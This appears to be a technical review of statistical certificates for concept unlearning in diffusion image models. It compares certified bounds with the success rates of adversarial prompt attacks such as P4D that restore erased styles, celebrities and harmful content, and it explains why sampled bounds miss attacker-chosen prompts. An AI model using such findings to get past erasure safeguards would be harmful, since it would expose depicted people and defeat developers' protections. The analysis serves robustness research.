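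$$p^* = P(F)\,P(\text{concept}\mid F) + P(\neg F)\,P(\text{concept}\mid \neg F) \le P(F) + P(\text{concept}\mid \neg F)$$

The inequality replaces two unknown probabilities with 1, their highest possible value. In effect, it assumes that every failed steering attempt produces the concept.

The classifiers report the two remaining probabilities, and they make mistakes. The proof assumes that the rate a classifier reports differs from the true rate by at most the classifier's error rate. This leaves four quantities to estimate from samples, namely the two reported rates and the two error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far each estimate can fall short. For $n$ independent trials with results between 0 and 1, a true mean $\mu$ and an observed mean $\hat{\mu}$,

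$$\Pr(\mu - \hat{\mu} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability below $\delta$, the tester needs $n \ge \ln(1/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples. Each of the four margins has a small chance of being too narrow, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one is too narrow is at most the sum of those four chances.

Mansi and colleagues work through an example with the unedited SDXL-Turbo and violence as the concept.

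| Quantity | Estimate | Margin | Chance the margin is too narrow | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering failures | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.1% | 138,156 |
| Errors of the embedding classifier | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.1% | 138,156 |
| Images in which the classifier finds violence | 0.158 | 0.015 | 0.4% | 12,270 |
| Errors of the image classifier | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.4% | 12,270 |

The formula gives the sample sizes. For steering failures, the sample size is $\ln(1000)/(2\times 0.005^2)$, or about 138,156. The two observed rates add up to 0.426, and the classifier errors and margins add up to 0.311, so the bound is 0.737 with 99% confidence.

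Only 0.158 of the 0.737 comes from images in which the classifier detected violence. The largest part, 0.268, comes from embeddings that the embedding classifier labeled as no longer carrying the concept, which are presumably the least likely to produce it. So a high bound can mean that the model often generates the concept, that the steering works poorly, or that the classifiers are inaccurate.

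### Results for six unlearning methods

Mansi and colleagues computed certificates for ten artistic styles, three kinds of harmful content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities. They tested six unlearning methods on both SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. Two of the methods are new to this report. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for the concept, and CoGFD separates the concept's features from others that occur with it. The table compares each bound with the highest success rate of any attack, averaged over the concepts in each category. The code for the P4D attack supports only one text encoder, so they ran it only on SD-Turbo.

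| Base model | Method | Styles: best attack | Styles: bound | Harmful: best attack | Harmful: bound | Celebrities: best attack | Celebrities: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | Concept Ablation | 0.384 | 0.395 | 0.279 | 0.289 | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| | ESD | 0.600 | 0.637 | 0.194 | 0.208 | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| | MACE | 0.502 | 0.427 | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.536 |
| | SSD | 0.383 | 0.546 | 0.467 | 0.711 | 0.133 | 0.652 |
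| | UCE | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.483 | 0.492 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| | CoGFD | 0.054 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Concept Ablation | 0.231 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| | ESD | 0.114 | 0.282 | 0.201 | 0.546 | 0.108 | 0.542 |
| | MACE | 0.108 | 0.501 | 0.369 | 0.325 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| | SSD | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.699 | 0.252 | 0.542 |
| | UCE | 0.204 | 0.259 | 0.308 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.508 |
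| | CoGFD | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.466 | 0.480 | 0.255 | 0.317 |

The gap between the certified bound and the best attack's success rate is largest for celebrities. With SSD on SD-Turbo, the bound is 0.652 and the best attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. With ESD on SDXL-Turbo, the figures are 0.542 and 10.8%. Computing a certificate took 25 minutes on one A100 graphics card, compared with 40 minutes for MMA-Diffusion and 114 for P4D.

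Mansi and colleagues report that the bounds exceed attack success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, and conclude that the attacks miss substantial leakage. That average appears to cover every attack, including the weak ones. The average gap is 11.4 points when only the best attack in each of the 36 cases is counted.

The conclusion doesn't follow from either figure, because an upper bound shows only that the concept appears at most this often. A bound of 1 would exceed every attack success rate but provide no information about the model. To show that attacks miss leakage, a tester would need a lower bound above the attack's success rate, or the images themselves. SSD's 0.652 for celebrities could reflect many recognisable faces, but the published averages don't separate flagged images from steering failures and classifier errors.

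### An average over embeddings

Mansi and colleagues define $p^*$ as an average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}_c$, which contradicts their claim that the bound "holds uniformly over the concept neighbourhood". If $p^*$ is at most 0.05, one embedding in 20 could still restore the concept every time. The bound is independent of how long an attacker searches only because it averages over embeddings drawn from $\mathcal{D}_c$ and doesn't model a search.

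In four of the 36 cases, a known attack succeeded more often than the certified bound. Three of these involve MACE. P4D succeeded on 50.2% of style prompts against MACE on SD-Turbo, where the bound was 42.7%, and an attack also exceeded MACE's bound for harmful content on both base models. In the fourth case, CoGFD on SDXL-Turbo styles, the attack barely exceeded the bound, at 15.3% against 15.1%. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the attack prompts don't come from $\mathcal{D}_c$, but they show that the certificate doesn't cover the prompts an attacker would use.

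The attacks also did better than sampling in many of the other cases. The four statistical margins add 0.04 to every bound. In 19 of the 36 cases, including the four exceptions, the best attack scored higher than the bound minus 0.04. If the published bounds follow the theorem, the attack in each of these cases succeeded more often than the concept appeared in the sampled images. For UCE on SDXL-Turbo, for example, the sampled images showed harmful content at most 26.9% of the time, while the best attack succeeded 30.8% of the time. Mansi and colleagues would count this case as close agreement because the bound is only 0.001 above the best attack.

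They explain the exceptions by saying that the successful adversarial prompts were barely coherent and had little connection in meaning to the concept, so steering along one direction could miss them. They call such prompts unrealistic and suggest training the steering classifier on them. They add that an average over only three harmful categories can depend heavily on one category.

The explanation is plausible, but a bound that leaves out meaningless strings doesn't cover someone running P4D. It can still describe how often the concept returns for people who phrase requests in unusual ways. Training on known adversarial prompts would extend the certificate to more of them, but a new attack could again find prompts in a direction the classifier hadn't learned.

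### Are the samples independent?

Each certificate needs 138,156 text samples, but Mansi and colleagues have only 600 validation prompts per concept, so they make about 230 steered copies of each prompt for the text measurements and about 20 for the images. They argue that the copies are independent because each uses a newly drawn steering distance and, for images, new noise. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the trials to come from different prompts or to have the same probability of success.

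This argument is correct if the bound is only about these 600 prompts, in which case the inequality limits the average failure rate across their neighbourhoods. It doesn't support a claim about other prompts for the same concept, because the copies of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a prompt that describes a celebrity's face in detail may restore the likeness in most of its 20 images.

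To make a claim about new prompts, the tester could average the results for each prompt and treat the 600 averages as the trials. At the same confidence levels, the margins would rise from 0.005 to 0.076 for the text measurements and from 0.015 to 0.068 for the images. If the tests of the classifiers also rely on 600 prompts, the four margins together would rise from 0.04 to 0.29, which would raise every bound in the results table by about 0.25. This still assumes that the 600 prompts are independent draws from the prompts of interest. For styles and celebrities, a language model wrote the prompts by paraphrasing short templates such as "An image of" followed by a name, so they probably resemble one another more than prompts from 600 different users would.

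The choice of steering distance also makes the embedding classifier's error rate hard to estimate. Mansi and colleagues draw the distances near the point where the classifier changes its answer, so many samples barely count as carrying the concept. Classifiers make most of their mistakes near that point, so an error rate measured on ordinary prompts would be too low for steered embeddings. It is unclear how anyone could label a steered embedding correctly when it corresponds to no text. The image classifier's error rate would likewise be too low if it were measured on clear pictures, since edited models often produce blurred or ambiguous ones.

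### Bounds smaller than their own error terms

The lowest bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. UCE's bound for styles on SD-Turbo is 0.051. The statistical margins take up 0.04 of this, leaving only 0.011 for steering failures, flagged images and the errors of both classifiers. But Mansi and colleagues report accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1% for the two classifiers on SD-Turbo. The classifiers' error rates alone therefore add up to 0.127, and adding the margins would give a bound of at least 0.167.

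The reported accuracies may be averages over many concepts, and a classifier could make far fewer mistakes on distinctive styles. But the worked example leads to a similar contradiction for harmful content. In that example, the parts of the bound that don't come from flagged images add up to 0.579. If an edit leaves the text encoder and classifiers unchanged, even a model that never drew violence would have a bound of 0.579 for violence. The average over the three harmful categories then couldn't be below about 0.22, even with perfect results for the other two, but Concept Ablation's average on SDXL-Turbo is 0.168.

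One possible explanation is that the published averages include only the two observed rates and leave out the error terms. If so, adding errors of the reported size would lift all four exceptions above the attack scores, but it would also triple or quadruple the lowest bounds. Another possibility is that the worked example used different data, since it mentions 714 validation prompts and the main experiments have 600. A table listing the four estimates separately for each concept would settle the question. Without one, a bound near 0.05 is weak evidence that a model rarely produces the concept.

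### Guarantees that cover every input within a distance

Image classifiers already have a guarantee of the kind that this certificate lacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a picture many times and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ an upper limit on the probability of any other. The smoothed answer then stays the same for *every* change to the picture smaller than

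$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sampling serves only to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the proof covers all the changes inside the radius, including those that an attacker would choose. The guarantee has a price in accuracy. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right 67% of the time, and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. For a radius of 3, the best certified figure was 12%.

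A developer could in principle apply the same mathematics to an unlearned model by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every embedding before generation. If the concept then appears with probability $q$ at one embedding, a related result that Cohen and colleagues cite implies that it appears with probability at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma)$ at any embedding within distance $r$. With $q = 1\%$, this limit is 9% for $r = \sigma$ and 37% for $r = 2\sigma$. The limit applies only if the released model adds the noise, and enough noise to cover distant adversarial prompts might ruin ordinary pictures.

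*Espresso* (2024) presents a worst-case certificate for a filter that checks finished images and doesn't change the generator's weights. The filter compares an image's embedding with descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable content. The certificate guarantees that the filter's decision stays the same for any change to that embedding smaller than a certified radius. This radius was below 0.15 for every concept tested, which is less than 1% of the embeddings' average length of 17. Unacceptable images were at least 7 away from acceptable ones. The researchers consider the bound loose and expect the filter to be more robust in practice, because a real attacker can only send prompts.

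### Other guarantees for concept unlearning

Other proposed guarantees for unlearning depend on assumptions that an attacker can violate, or cover something other than the concept's return. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar a prompt's embedding is to the concept's direction, then subtracts a matching amount of that direction before generation. The analysis assumes that this similarity separates prompts with the concept from prompts without it, apart from a small share of each. That may be true of ordinary prompts, but an attacker would look for the exceptions. Xiong and colleagues also found that the denoiser can bring the concept back after the embedding is edited, so they offer an optional check of the finished image.

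Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, make the stronger claim that no adversarial prompt can recover a concept if their training succeeds completely. They train the generator against a discriminator that tries to tell whether the prompt contained the concept. Complete success would make the images statistically independent of whether it did, but that doesn't rule out a successful adversarial prompt. Suppose that one in 1,000 concept prompts and one in 1,000 neutral prompts always produce a church, and that the images are otherwise alike. Nobody could tell from the images which kind of prompt was used, yet anyone who finds one of those prompts gets a church every time. Fu and colleagues also claim that an attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as the number of queries grows, but extra queries can't make success less likely for an attacker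 who is free to ignore the results.

In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case bound on what the edit preserves. They enclose activations near the target concept in boxes and limit how much the edit can change a layer's output for every point in the protected boxes. They use interval arithmetic to compute the largest and smallest possible change over a whole box at once. They do not prove a matching bound on how often the erased concept returns, but test this with ordinary attacks.

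Certified unlearning also has an older meaning, the removal of particular training data. According to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these guarantees limit how much the unlearned model can differ from one retrained without the deleted data. They help little with a concept such as nudity, because developers rarely have a list of the data to delete.

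Research on language models offers a more modest guarantee. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model edited to forget Harry Potter seemed to have lost the information when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave correct answers under random sampling. The method uses random samples to bound, with high probability, how often the model leaks information. The equivalent for an image generator is an upper confidence limit on how often a single prompt produces the erased concept, estimated from many random seeds.

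### What a guarantee would have to cover

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every allowed prompt. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, define $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning this way:

$$\Pr_{\xi}\left[O(f_{\theta'}(p,\xi)) = 1\right] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } p\in\mathcal{P}$$

This is the same as requiring $R_{\max}$, the failure rate of the most damaging prompt, to be at most $\varepsilon$.

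Sampling alone can't establish this for a realistic set of prompts. With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, there are about $2.8\times10^{23}$ ways to add five tokens to a single prompt. To be 99% confident that none of the resulting prompts restores the concept more than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 5,800 images from each, all without the concept. That is feasible for one prompt but not for all of them. A proof therefore has to cover many prompts at once, for example by showing that the probability of the concept returning can't change much between nearby embeddings.

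Such a guarantee would probably also cost some retention. Wang and colleagues compare the activations that different concepts produce in the denoiser. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the target's region of activations that overlaps with those of other concepts, and $L$ a limit on how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations change. They derive

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

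where $\gamma$ is the average change that the edit makes to the activations of other concepts. The reasoning is that an edit has to move the target's activations far enough to suppress it, and it moves the shared part for the other concepts too. The theorem relies on several assumptions, including that any robust edit moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. The factor $1-\varepsilon$ also presumes that the original model draws the target every time, and the bound is weaker if it doesn't.

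Their experiments fit the prediction. They tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles in turn. No method, on average, both suppressed the target on more than 90% of prompts that named it and kept over 80% of the model's ability to draw closely related concepts. STEREO suppressed the target almost completely but kept only 18% of that ability. It kept less when the target had a higher estimated overlap with related concepts. It kept 32% of the ability to draw related buildings after erasing castles, which had the least overlap, and 2% of the ability to draw related animals after erasing dogs, which had the most.

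These figures don't measure $\varepsilon$, because the tests for indirect leakage used a fixed set of prompts, such as ones that mention a jockey and a racetrack but no horse. The worst case for each of the 13 models could be much higher.
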